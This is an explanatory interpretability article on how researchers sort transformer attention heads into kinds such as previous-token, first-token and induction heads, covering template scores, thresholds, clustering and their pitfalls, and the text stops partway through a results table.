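# Classifying attention heads by behaviour and geometry

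## What is an attention head, and what does sorting heads involve?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Each token position has a vector of numbers, which each layer adds to in turn. Attention heads are units that work in parallel within a layer, and each one copies transformed information from earlier positions to the current one. They are the only parts of a standard transformer that move information between positions.

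Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small open model, has 24 layers with 8 attention heads each, or 192 heads in all. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced browsable pages for more than 36,000 heads from 37 models. Nobody can study that many one by one, so researchers sort heads into kinds, such as "previous-token heads" and "induction heads".

### The computation

Most researchers who take transformers apart follow the description in Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The running vector at a position is the residual stream. Each component reads it through a linear map and adds its own output back, so at any depth the vector equals the token's initial embedding plus everything that earlier components have added. A layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward block. If $x_i$ is the residual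 stream at position $i$, as a row vector, and $o_i^h$ is the output of head $h$ there, the heads change the stream by simple addition:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_h o_i^h$$

Real models also normalise the vector before each reading. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) omits this step from its formulas, as most treatments do.

A head has four learned matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, shrink the residual stream to a much shorter vector of length $d_{\text{head}}$ (64 in GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions). They give each position a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = x_i W_K$ and a value $v_i = x_i W_V$. The head then scores every pair of positions by how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$:

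$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & j \le i \\ -\infty & j > i \end{cases}$$

The term $M$ is the causal mask. It stops a position from drawing on later tokens, which are the very tokens the model has to predict. A softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the fourth matrix, $W_O$, expands the weighted mix of values back to full size:

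$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

The matrix $A$ is the attention pattern. Suppose the third token of a text has scores of 0, 3.4 and 0.5 for the three positions available to it. The exponentials are 1, about 30 and about 1.65, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.03, 0.92 and 0.05. Saying that the head "attends" to the second token means only that its weight, 0.92, is large. Because the weights must sum to one, the head still distributes all of its weight when no earlier token matches its query.

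### Where a head looks and what it writes

Substituting the definitions shows that the four matrices only ever act in pairs. The score depends on $x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$, and the output is $\sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$ is the QK circuit, which decides where the head attends. The product $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$ is the OV circuit, which decides what the head writes from there. (Many current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so in those models the distance between two tokens enters the score alongside $W_{QK}$.)

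Two heads can therefore have identical attention patterns and still do different things. For example, two heads might both put all their weight on the word "red" when the current token is "fox". One has an OV circuit that passes on the identity of the token, which records at "fox" that the previous word was "red". The other passes on only the fact that the previous word was an adjective. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation between attention patterns and OV circuits with a thought experiment in which they run the model once to record all the attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns frozen. In a model made only of attention layers, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, and the OV circuits account for all of it.

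*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the OV circuit as the opaque half of an attention head, because anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it, while the coordinates of a value vector need not correspond to anything a person could name. This is probably a large part of why so many head categories are named for where the heads attend.

### Two small attention patterns

Take the five tokens "Then red fox and red". A previous-token head, one that attends mainly to the token just before the current one, might have this pattern (the numbers are invented; each row is the current token, each column a token it can attend to):

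| | Then | red | fox | and | red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Then** | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **red** | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **fox** | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| **and** | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0 |
| **red** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

The zeros above the diagonal come from the causal mask, and the large weights form a stripe one step below it. A first-token head, also known as a BOS head or attention-sink head, has its large weights in the first column:

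| | Then | red | fox | and | red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Then** | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **red** | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **fox** | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| **and** | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0 |
| **red** | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The top two rows barely differ between the tables because the mask lets the first token attend only to itself, and in the second row the previous token is the first token. In rows three to five, the first-token head puts an average of 0.04 of its attention on the previous token. Including row two raises the average to 0.26, which could be mistaken for a moderate preference.

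The second table is also misleading about how much information the head moves. Elhage and colleagues note that when nothing matches, heads sometimes use certain tokens as a resting position, where the value vectors are small. They therefore multiply each attention weight by the length of its value vector. If the value vector at "Then" had a length of 0.1 and the others a length of 1, the 0.86 in the last row would shrink to 0.086, less than the 0.14 that the other four tokens contribute together. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, make the same objection to reading attention weights alone.

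### Induction, the running example

After "Then red fox and red", a reasonable guess for the next token is "fox", because "fox" followed "red" earlier. Elhage and colleagues worked out how two heads in different layers produce this guess.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from "fox" back to "red" and writes information about "red" into the residual stream at "fox". The position now carries a record of what came before it.
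2. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query at the final "red" from the current token. It forms its keys partly from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key that matches is the one at "fox". The head attends there, and its OV circuit copies "fox", which raises the probability of "fox" as the next token.

An induction head relies on keys that contain information about each token's predecessor. An earlier head must write that information, so a one-layer model cannot do this. Induction heads can also take forms other than this minimal version. After fixing a bug in one of their diagrams, Elhage and colleagues found that two of the induction heads in their small model also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

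They also observed that when the current token has not appeared earlier, an induction head attends to the first token and contributes nothing. So on the five-token text, a good induction head's pattern looks like the first-token table in every row but the last.

Researchers test whether a head matters for such a prediction by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero, its mean output or a value from another input. If the model then stops predicting "fox", the head contributed to the prediction, at least on that kind of text.

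### Five choices behind any taxonomy

Sorting heads requires choosing a signature, the inputs to measure it on, a distance between signatures, a rule for forming groups from those distances, and a test of the result. Published taxonomies often leave one or two of these choices implicit.

A signature is any measured description of a head. It can be a single number, such as the entropy of the head's attention, which is low when most of the weight is on a few tokens. The two example heads have similar entropies (0.7 and 0.9 bits in the last row, out of a possible 2.3), although they attend to different places. A signature can also be computed from the weights alone. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) scores every pair of components that could communicate by how well the directions one writes align with the directions the other reads. This map shows which channels the weights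 permit, but measuring how much passes through them on actual text requires running the model.

Running the model requires choosing inputs, and the choice can affect how heads are classified. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help and only induction can work. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, compute a similar score on ordinary text. They point out that it misses looser forms of induction, such as when a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the words sound alike. The sample matters somewhat even within a single task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), role labels based on attention statistics agreed for 77–87% of heads between draws of inputs.

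The choice of distance determines which heads count as similar. Comparing the two example tables entry by entry gives a difference of 1.74 out of a maximum of 2 in the last row. But a head that attends two tokens back would be about as far from the previous-token head as the first-token head is, because the large weights again fall in different cells. A distance that measured how far the weight has to move between positions would put the one-back and two-back heads close together. Either distance is valid, and which one to use depends on whether "attends nearby" should count as a kind of head.

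The next step is to group the heads, using a clustering algorithm or just a cut-off. For each of six kinds of target, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) divides a head's attention to the target position by what an even spread over the other tokens would give. It assigns the head to the kind with the highest ratio, provided that ratio exceeds 30. On a 256-token text with one target position, this threshold is only about 12% of the head's attention. The rule can also hide a head's secondary behaviour. A head with 60% of its attention on the first token and 30% on the induction target would count as a first-token head, as do at least 70% of heads in some of Xu's models. For those models, Xu therefore screens all heads for one behaviour at a time.

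The rule used to classify heads can change which labels they get. In GPT-2 small, an influential 2023 circuit analysis labelled four heads as induction heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) revisited those labels by ranking heads on scores and looking at the top ten, and only two of the four kept the label.

Finally, the groups need to be tested with evidence that wasn't used to form them. Xu uses ablation. In one 51-million-parameter model trained to retrieve a code word, zeroing four selected heads cut accuracy from about 0.96 to about 0.20, while zeroing four random heads in the same layer left it unchanged. Xu states that no step of the procedure is sound alone, which seems right, because without the ablation we would know only that the selected heads had striking attention patterns.

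### Three things a label can claim

Calling a head an "induction head" can mean that it looks a certain way, belongs to a recurring kind, or does a certain job. People easily confuse these meanings, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Describing what a head's attention looks like requires only its attention patterns over enough text. For example, *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) links diagonal lines to induction heads and vertical stripes to heads that pick out rare tokens or letters. A head that attends mostly to the first token also produces a vertical stripe, so one pattern may fit more than one label.

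Saying that a head belongs to a recurring kind implies that there are more heads like it and that the group stands apart from the rest. According to Olsson and colleagues, the term "induction head" began as a name for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that turned up together. They later defined an induction head as one that attends to the token that followed an earlier match and raises that token's probability. They acknowledge that in practice the measurements form a continuum, with a clear subset of heads far above chance.

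Which heads count as induction heads also depends on the definition. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* scores induction by attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token (the first "red" in the example). The usual target is the token after it ("fox"), and switching to that target leaves 86.9% of labels unchanged. But only 100 of 1,088 heads, about 9%, show the usual induction pattern, so the 13% of labels that change could include all of them.

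Whether a head does a particular job is a causal question, so its attention pattern alone can't settle it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which match human intuition, from faithful ones, which correctly predict the effects of an intervention. It cites 2019 experiments in which Jain and Wallace substituted very different attention weights and got the same predictions. Those experiments mostly used older recurrent networks, so they are a reason for caution about transformers but don't establish the same result for them. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence that induction heads drive most learning from context in small attention-only models, but only correlational evidence for large models. A previous-token head is easy to recognise from its attention pattern, but the pattern doesn't show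 that a later head depends on it.

Different uses of head categories depend on different claims. Grouping heads that look similar can already narrow down what to study by helping researchers decide which of 36,000 heads to examine first. Applying a finding from one model to another requires that the same kind of head appear in both. Engineering uses require knowing what a head does. *HydraHead* (2026), for example, uses causal analysis of individual heads to guide the design of a model that mixes types of attention.

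Monitoring has an even stricter requirement, because a head is a useful alarm only if it does one job and little else. Earlier work had identified a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 as measuring line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues re-examined this head and found that on ordinary text it also links the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776.

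## How are heads labelled by tests for a known behaviour?

The quickest way to label a head is to decide in advance which token a given kind of head should attend to, then measure how much of the head's attention goes to that token. This measurement is called a template score. One ordinary run of the model on some text gives the scores for all its heads.

### Four places to look

For each position $i$ in a text, let $\tau(i)$ be the position that the template picks out, and let $Q$ be the set of positions where the template applies. A head's score is its average attention to the target:

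$$S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q} A_{i,\tau(i)}$$

The four common scores differ only in the target. Write $p(i)$ for the position where the token at $i$ appeared earlier.

| Score | Target $\tau(i)$ | Target for the last token of "Then red fox and red" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | $i-1$ | "and" |
| First-token | $1$ | "Then" |
| Duplicate-token | $p(i)$ | the first "red" |
| Induction (prefix matching) | $p(i)+1$ | "fox" |

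At that last token, the example previous-token head scores 0.90, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, in the order of the table. The example first-token head scores 0.03, 0.86, 0.03 and 0.04.

In very short texts the targets can coincide. In "red fox red", the token after the first "red" is also the previous token, so a previous-token head would get an excellent induction score. Long stretches of repeated random tokens avoid this. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a start marker, 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again, so the induction target is always 49 positions back, and averages over 30 such sequences. (A head that simply attended 49 tokens back would also pass. Varying the length of the repeat would catch it.)

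Published prefix-matching scores may measure attention to different tokens because "prefix matching" has more than one definition. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines it as attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which is the duplicate-token target. So does *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post that separates the competing definitions of the term. Both credit the score to Olsson and colleagues, whose induction heads attend to the token after that copy.

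Attention alone can't show whether a head also raises the probability of the token it attends to, so researchers test that with a separate copying score. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traces how GPT-2 small works out which person a sentence should name next, multiplies the head's output by the model's output vector for the correct next token $B$:

$$c_i = o_i \cdot u_B$$

Here $u_B$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of $B$. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* compares a similar quantity with the head's effect on 512 random tokens that don't appear in the text. It expresses the difference in standard deviations, so a head doesn't score higher just because its outputs are large.

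*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) calculates copying from the weights instead. The matrix $W_E W_{OV} W_U$, where $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ turns vectors into token scores, describes how attending to each token would change the score of every possible next token. If its eigenvalues are $\lambda_k$, the copying score is

$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

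A positive eigenvalue means that attending to some mixture of tokens raises the scores of that same mixture. A perfect copier scores 1.

Copying without prefix matching is weak evidence of induction. *Interpretability in the Wild* labelled some heads "name movers" because they copy people's names to the end of a sentence. On repeated random tokens, most of these heads also affected the score of the correct next token, and some lowered it.

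### Attention compared with a baseline

An attention score of 0.1 is unremarkable in a ten-token text and striking in a text of a thousand tokens. The ratio that Xu uses, which compares attention to the target with an even spread over the other tokens, corrects for this. With $T$ tokens in the text, $k$ of them targets, and attention $a$ to the target, the selectivity ratio is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{a}{1/(T-k)} = a\,(T-k)$$

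Xu calculates this ratio for the four targets above, for the current token, and for the average of the tokens two to five places back. Xu then labels the head by whichever of these has the highest ratio, if that ratio is at least 30.

In a text of 256 tokens with one target of each kind, the baseline is 1/255, or about 0.004. If a head gives 0.20 of its attention to the induction target, 0.10 to the first token and 0.02 to the previous token, its ratios are 51, 25.5 and 5.1, which makes it an induction head. It also passes the stricter threshold of 50 that Xu uses when choosing induction heads to ablate. If the text had 128 tokens and the head divided its attention in the same way, its highest ratio would be 25.4 and it would get no label. In a 30-token text, no head could reach the labelling threshold of 30. Ratios are therefore comparable between models only if the texts are equally long.

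Xu's reported ratios can't all come from this formula. On 256 tokens it cannot exceed 255, yet Xu reports a previous-token ratio of 81,792 for one head in Pythia 160M, a small open model. In a worked example on another model, Xu divides by the head's measured attention to the other positions, which is probably the explanation. The two versions nearly agree at the threshold, where a head needs 11.8% of its attention on the target under the printed formula and 10.5% under the measured baseline. They diverge for sharply focused heads:

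| Attention to target | Printed formula | Measured baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 27 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 230 | 2,295 |
| 0.999 | 255 | about 255,000 |

The choice of baseline rarely decides which heads get a label, but a ratio in the tens of thousands mostly means that the head gave almost no attention to other tokens. In a follow-up, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) had to use higher-precision arithmetic for early versions of Pythia 1B because the baselines were too small for the usual number format, which made the ratios undefined.

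The thresholds come from experience with particular models. Xu chose 50 because zeroing every head above it in Pythia 410M reduced accuracy on the induction test to zero. In Pythia 1B, Xu had to lower the threshold to 10 to bring accuracy to zero, which added eight heads to the original three. In OLMo 1B, another open model, the two heads above 100 accounted for nearly the whole effect. When Xu measured the induction ratio with randomly chosen targets, the 99th percentile was below 2 in every model tested. The procedure therefore leaves a head with a ratio of 20 unlabelled, even though that ratio is far above chance.

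Other researchers set the cut-off by rank. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* calls a head an induction head if it is in the top 5% on both prefix matching and copying. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 heads, so at most about 51 can pass, and two or three would pass by chance if the two scores were unrelated. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) takes the 16 heads with the highest induction scores. This is reasonable for the paper's comparison experiment, but it can't show how many induction heads a model has, because it would select 16 heads even in an untrained model.

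### The role lists of 2019

Researchers were already writing down criteria for head roles in 2019, though for a different type of model. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied the encoder of translation models, the part that reads the source sentence. It has no causal mask, so its heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. There were 48 heads per encoder. The researchers first ranked them by how much they contributed to the model's top prediction, then looked at the attention of the highest-ranked heads and named three roles:

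- A *positional* head puts its largest attention weight on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice this was the previous or the next token.
- A *syntactic* head puts its largest weight on a word in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb's object. It has to do so at least 10% more often than a baseline that always guesses the most common relative position for that relation.
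- A *rare-word* head points to the least frequent tokens in the sentence.

The baseline matters when testing for syntactic heads, because grammatically related words are often neighbours. In an English–Russian model trained on film subtitles, the best head for finding a noun's adjective was right 81% of the time, but always guessing the adjective's usual position relative to the noun was right 80% of the time. The best head for finding an object's verb was right 84% of the time against a baseline of 46%, so only this second result is good evidence that a head follows grammar.

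The rare-word role had no such criterion, and the evidence for it was a single first-layer head in each model. In the subtitle model, this head pointed to the rarest token in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%. These figures exclude sentences made up entirely of very common tokens.

Voita and colleagues also trained the models to switch off as many heads as possible. When 17 of the 48 heads remained, all the named roles were still present. With fewer heads, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. This suggests that a role can move from one head to another when a model has fewer heads available.

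BERT is a text encoder that Google released in 2018. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, credits Clark and colleagues (2019) with showing that individual BERT heads specialise in grammatical dependencies and in coreference, the link between expressions that refer to the same thing.

Later work on language models mostly dropped these lists. In *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) call many conclusions about BERT-era models outdated and survey only models that, like GPT, read from left to right. They sort heads that other researchers had described into four stages taken from accounts of human problem-solving: recalling knowledge, identifying what is in the context, latent reasoning, and preparing the output. The stages are defined by function, so a head's attention pattern alone isn't enough to place it in one.

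To label many heads at once, researchers now use the previous-token, first-token, duplicate-token and induction templates. The previous-token template still covers the positional role, but none of the four covers syntactic roles. Tests on random tokens could not detect syntactic heads anyway, because random tokens have no grammar. Syntactic heads may therefore have disappeared from the standard lists as much because of the choice of test text as because of any change in the models.

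### Labelling 1,088 heads

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives a complete labelling rule and tests how much the labels depend on it. The paper covers every head in five Pythia models, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each test text is a list of unrelated words: five words, a sixth, ten distractors, and then the first five again. The model has to continue with the sixth word.

At the final position, the paper measures four statistics for each head. Three are attention to the previous token, to the first token and to the earlier copy of the current token, with thresholds of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.15. The fourth is the entropy of the head's attention. The rule then works as follows:

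1. Divide each of the three attention values by its threshold.
2. If the largest result is above 1 and at least 1.5 times the next largest, give the head that label.
3. Otherwise, call the head "diffuse" if its entropy is 3 bits or more.
4. If its entropy is lower, give it the highest-scoring label that passes its threshold, or "diffuse" if none does.

Suppose a head gives 0.36 of its attention to the first token and 0.22 to the previous one. Dividing by the thresholds gives 1.2 and 1.1, so neither is dominant. If the head spreads the remaining 0.42 evenly over the other 20 tokens, its entropy is about 3.35 bits and the rule labels it diffuse. If it puts all 0.42 on the answer word, its entropy is about 1.5 bits and the rule labels it a first-token head. This label fits poorly, since the head's largest weight is on the token that an induction head should find, but none of the four statistics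 measures attention to the answer word.

The paper's text puts first-token heads at 35–63% of all heads, depending on the model, though its table of roles goes up to 67.2%. Diffuse heads made up roughly another quarter to a third. Only 2–6% got the induction label, a total of 27 heads across the five models, compared with the 100 that attend to the answer word.

Because there are so few induction labels, the 86.9% agreement between the two induction targets is almost useless for judging them. A rule that never labelled a head an induction head could agree with the original on 97.5% of heads.

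Halving or doubling the three thresholds changes 7–35% of labels. Labels also depend on the input, so the paper measures them on its own copying task instead of taking them from earlier work. They differ between draws of inputs, and Xu found that they can also vary within a single set of texts. After labelling heads in a GPT-2-sized model at the last token, Xu repeated the test at five positions. Eleven of the 14 heads that had seemed to attend mainly to the current token kept that label at all five, and seven of the nine previous-token heads kept theirs.

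First-token labels need particular care here, because they may only mean that this text gave the head nothing to match.

Conclusions about groups of heads were more reliable than individual labels. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used an automated search to find the connections each model needs for copying, then identified which heads recurred across rarer and more common words. Among the recurring heads, first-token heads were underrepresented and previous-token heads overrepresented in all 25 combinations of model and threshold setting. The overrepresentation was statistically significant in 20 of them. If mislabelled heads are a modest share of a group, they make a difference between groups harder to detect but don't necessarily remove it.

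### A new category in GPT-2 small

Balogh began with a behaviour, detecting whether a token has appeared before, and looked for heads that fit it. A Bloom filter is a data structure that checks whether an item has been stored. It never misses a stored item, but it sometimes reports one that hasn't been stored. A head with the same profile would attend strongly to exact repeats, and occasionally to words that only resemble the current one.

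To test for this, Balogh wrote 100 sets of three sentences. One sentence repeats a word such as "doctor", another replaces the second "doctor" with "physician", and the third repeats no content word. Balogh measured selectivity by dividing a head's attention to the true repeat by its attention from a non-repeated word to a random earlier position. A candidate head needed a selectivity above 3, a mean attention above 0.05 to the repeated word, and a miss rate below 10%.

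Four of GPT-2 small's 144 heads passed, with selectivities of 51 to 146. The next highest head reached 2.7, so almost any sensible threshold would have picked the same four. This gap is a much stronger basis for a category than a threshold placed within a continuous range of scores.

One of the four was still mislabelled. A real Bloom filter makes more false reports as it fills up, and Balogh had found that head 0 in layer 3 appeared to do this almost exactly as theory predicts. But the texts with more distinct tokens were also longer, so Balogh repeated the test with every text fixed at 200 tokens, counting a false report whenever a new word gave more than 0.1 of its attention to the earlier text. The head made false reports 100% of the time, even with only five distinct tokens in the earlier text, and so did ordinary heads used as controls. Balogh relabelled it as a head that attends to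 earlier text in general.

The other three survived. Two stayed at or below 4% false reports with as many as 180 distinct tokens. The third's rate rose from 62.7% at five tokens to 97.3% at 20 and 100% at 50. Balogh reports that this head fits the Bloom filter formula perfectly. The data are good evidence that the head saturates but much weaker evidence for the formula, because the fit has two adjustable parameters and five data points, three of which are at 100%.

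With the correction, Balogh's count for GPT-2 small is:

| Category | Heads | Layers (counting from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom filter | 3 | 0–1 |
| Previous-token | 11 | 2–6 |
| Induction | 16 | 5–11 |
| None of these | 114 | |

No head belongs to more than one of the table's three categories, but the Bloom filter heads are also duplicate-token heads, ranking first, second and fourth in the model on a duplicate-token test. Balogh acknowledges that these heads were already known. The new claim is that they respond to repeated tokens in general, whereas earlier work had described duplicate-token heads in connection with repeated names. On Balogh's index of how well the response carries over to other repeated tokens, they average 0.70, compared with 0.49 for other duplicate-token heads.

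Balogh ablated the original four heads by replacing their outputs with their averages. The model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) then rose by 9.3% on sentences with repeats and by 13.0% on sentences without them. So although the heads most visibly respond to repeats, the model evidently uses their output for other things too.

### Heads without a label

Balogh's tests leave 79% of GPT-2 small's heads unlabelled. Some of these may do something that nobody tested for. Xu lists several known kinds of head that the six templates omit, including heads that suppress copying and backup heads, which take over when others fail. Changing the target can also reveal other heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) measured attention to the last token of a word, and heads with high scores tended to copy whole concepts. However, the study's attention scores only loosely matched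 how strongly heads copied in causal tests.

Other unnamed heads may fall just short of a threshold or divide their attention between several targets. Xu describes a head in Pythia 410M with a first-token ratio of 287 and an induction ratio of 124. Under the highest-ratio rule, it is a first-token head, but ablating it alone halved the model's induction performance. Publishing all of a head's scores would preserve this information and let readers apply their own cut-offs.

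Despite these gaps, template tests are a sensible first step because they need little computation. Balogh's whole study took about two hours of processor time on a Mac mini, and the same random-token test can run on any language model. But such a test can't suggest a category the researcher hasn't thought of. Voita and colleagues found the rare-word head by following their importance ranking, and defined it afterwards.

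Some tests measure a head's attention without naming a behaviour. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026), a study of replacing heads in trained models, describes each head by its attention to the most recent 64 tokens, its attention to the first token, its largest single weight, and its entropy as a fraction of the maximum possible. The heads it selected for replacement gave an average of 0.023% of their attention to the first token, so first-token attention is not what they have in common. The paper explicitly does not assign them a linguistic function.

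## What groups appear when attention patterns are compared directly?

Researchers can group heads by comparing their whole attention patterns instead of testing for a known behaviour, and then work out what the heads in each group have in common. The comparison requires a measure of how different two patterns are.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Each row of an attention pattern is a probability distribution. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between two distributions $p$ and $q$ by comparing each with their average, $m$:

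$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q), \qquad \mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j q_j \ln\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. It is 0 for identical rows and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for rows that put their weight on entirely different tokens.

Suppose one head's row is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and another's is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Their average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), so the first sum is

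$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.45} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.45} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.460 - 0.150 + 0 = 0.310$$

The second sum has the same terms in a different order, so the divergence is about 0.31 nats.

If the second head attended mainly to the third token instead, with a row of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the divergence would still be 0.31. Like an entry-by-entry comparison, the divergence doesn't depend on how far apart the tokens are.

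Researchers compare two heads by adding up the divergences over all the rows. For the two example heads on "Then red fox and red", the last row contributes about 0.51 nats and the second row less than 0.001.

### Two groupings of BERT's heads

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, used this measure on the 144 heads of the smaller of BERT's two standard versions. They ran the model on Wikipedia passages and calculated the total divergence between every pair of heads, then plotted the heads as points on a plane so that the distances between them matched the divergences as closely as possible.

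The map had several clusters, many of which matched behaviours that the researchers had already found by other means. For example, four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. Other heads, mostly in the lower layers, spread their attention so widely that no word got more than about 10% of it.

Heads in the same layer also tended to be close together. This surprised Clark and colleagues because earlier work had improved translation models by training heads to differ from each other. They suggested that the duplication might come from attention dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some attention weights to zero.

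Another possible reason is the attention that heads give to the separator token, which marks the end of each passage. In their data, this token receives more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10. If two heads each give 0.6 of their attention to the separator and divide the other 0.4 among entirely different tokens, their divergence is only $0.4 \ln 2$, or about 0.28 nats. They would seem more alike than the two heads in the worked example, even though they share only the separator.

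Heads seem to attend to the separator mainly when their usual function doesn't apply. Clark and colleagues found a head that links objects to their verbs, and in that head most words other than nouns attend to the separator. They also found that, from layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to the separator barely affect BERT's output. Heads in the same layer may therefore look alike partly because they attend to the same tokens when their functions don't apply. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) mainly matches heads between refits (models trained again from a different random start), but it also found that heads in middle layers were less like their neighbours than heads in early or late layers.

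Clark and colleagues identified their clusters by eye. Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, used a clustering algorithm on the 384 heads of the larger BERT. They first reduced each head's attention to 21 numbers:

- the share that goes to the current token itself;
- the shares that go to the start marker, the separator, commas and full stops;
- the shares that go to 16 distance bands, each one-sixteenth as wide as the text is long.

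They averaged these numbers over 1,000 passages from a question-answering dataset and then ran k-means. This algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each head to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its heads, and repeats until nothing changes. With four centres, it produced these types:

| Type | Published share | Heads | Where most attention goes | Main layers |
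|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 26.04% | 100 | Spread widely, including distant tokens | Earliest |
| Diagonal | 25.56% | 102 | Nearby tokens, with some on special tokens | Almost all |
| Dense and vertical | 34.11% | 131 | Distant tokens and special tokens | Middle |
| Vertical | 13.28% | 51 | Special tokens | Higher |

The head counts in the table are calculated from the published shares, which add up to only 98.99%. The published share for diagonal heads, 25.56%, is almost certainly a misprint, because no whole number of heads gives that figure. The other three shares correspond to whole numbers of heads, which leaves 102 diagonal heads, or 26.56%.

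To test the grouping, Guan and colleagues repeated it ten times on random halves of the data. About 96% of heads got the same type every time. The figure was between 94% and 96% for three versions of BERT fine-tuned on specific tasks. Many heads kept their type after fine-tuning, although some in the highest layers changed.

The types evidently don't depend much on which half of the data is clustered. But this stability is weak evidence that there are four separate kinds of head. If heads varied smoothly, k-means would still divide them into four groups, and only the heads near the boundaries would be likely to change groups. Guan and colleagues also got stable results with three and five clusters. They preferred four because they could see four clumps in a two-dimensional plot and interpret each one.

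The 21 features also limit which types can emerge. Guan and colleagues designed them to capture patterns that earlier researchers had described, such as diagonal and vertical stripes, so it is not very surprising that the resulting types matched patterns Kovaleva and colleagues had labelled by hand in 2019.

### A neural network trained on attention patterns

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* introduces AP-MAE, a masked autoencoder that replaces hand-picked features of attention patterns with learned ones. A masked autoencoder is a neural network that learns regularities in images by filling in hidden parts of them. The patterns came from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters and 720, 1,152 and 1,920 heads respectively.

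Training worked as follows:

1. Run a StarCoder2 model on exactly 256 tokens of code, which gives each head a pattern of 256 by 256 weights.
2. Take the logarithm of every weight.
3. Cut the pattern into squares of 32 by 32 and discard those entirely above the diagonal, which the causal mask leaves empty. This leaves 36 squares.
4. Hide half of the squares. A 24-layer encoder summarises the visible ones, and an 8-layer decoder tries to reconstruct the rest.

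The logarithm was essential because a few tokens receive most of a head's attention, and errors on those tokens would otherwise dominate the training. Without it, the reconstructed squares were corrupted. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between weights of 0.001 and 0.01 counts as much as the difference between 0.1 and 1, so AP-MAE can learn from faint structure that would hardly affect a Jensen–Shannon comparison.

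Each StarCoder2 model had its own AP-MAE, trained on 72 million patterns in under 100 GPU hours. The researchers then tested each AP-MAE on patterns from the other two models. The table gives the average reconstruction error, in thousandths:

| AP-MAE trained on | Tested on 3B | Tested on 7B | Tested on 15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 7.07 | 7.78 | 9.53 |
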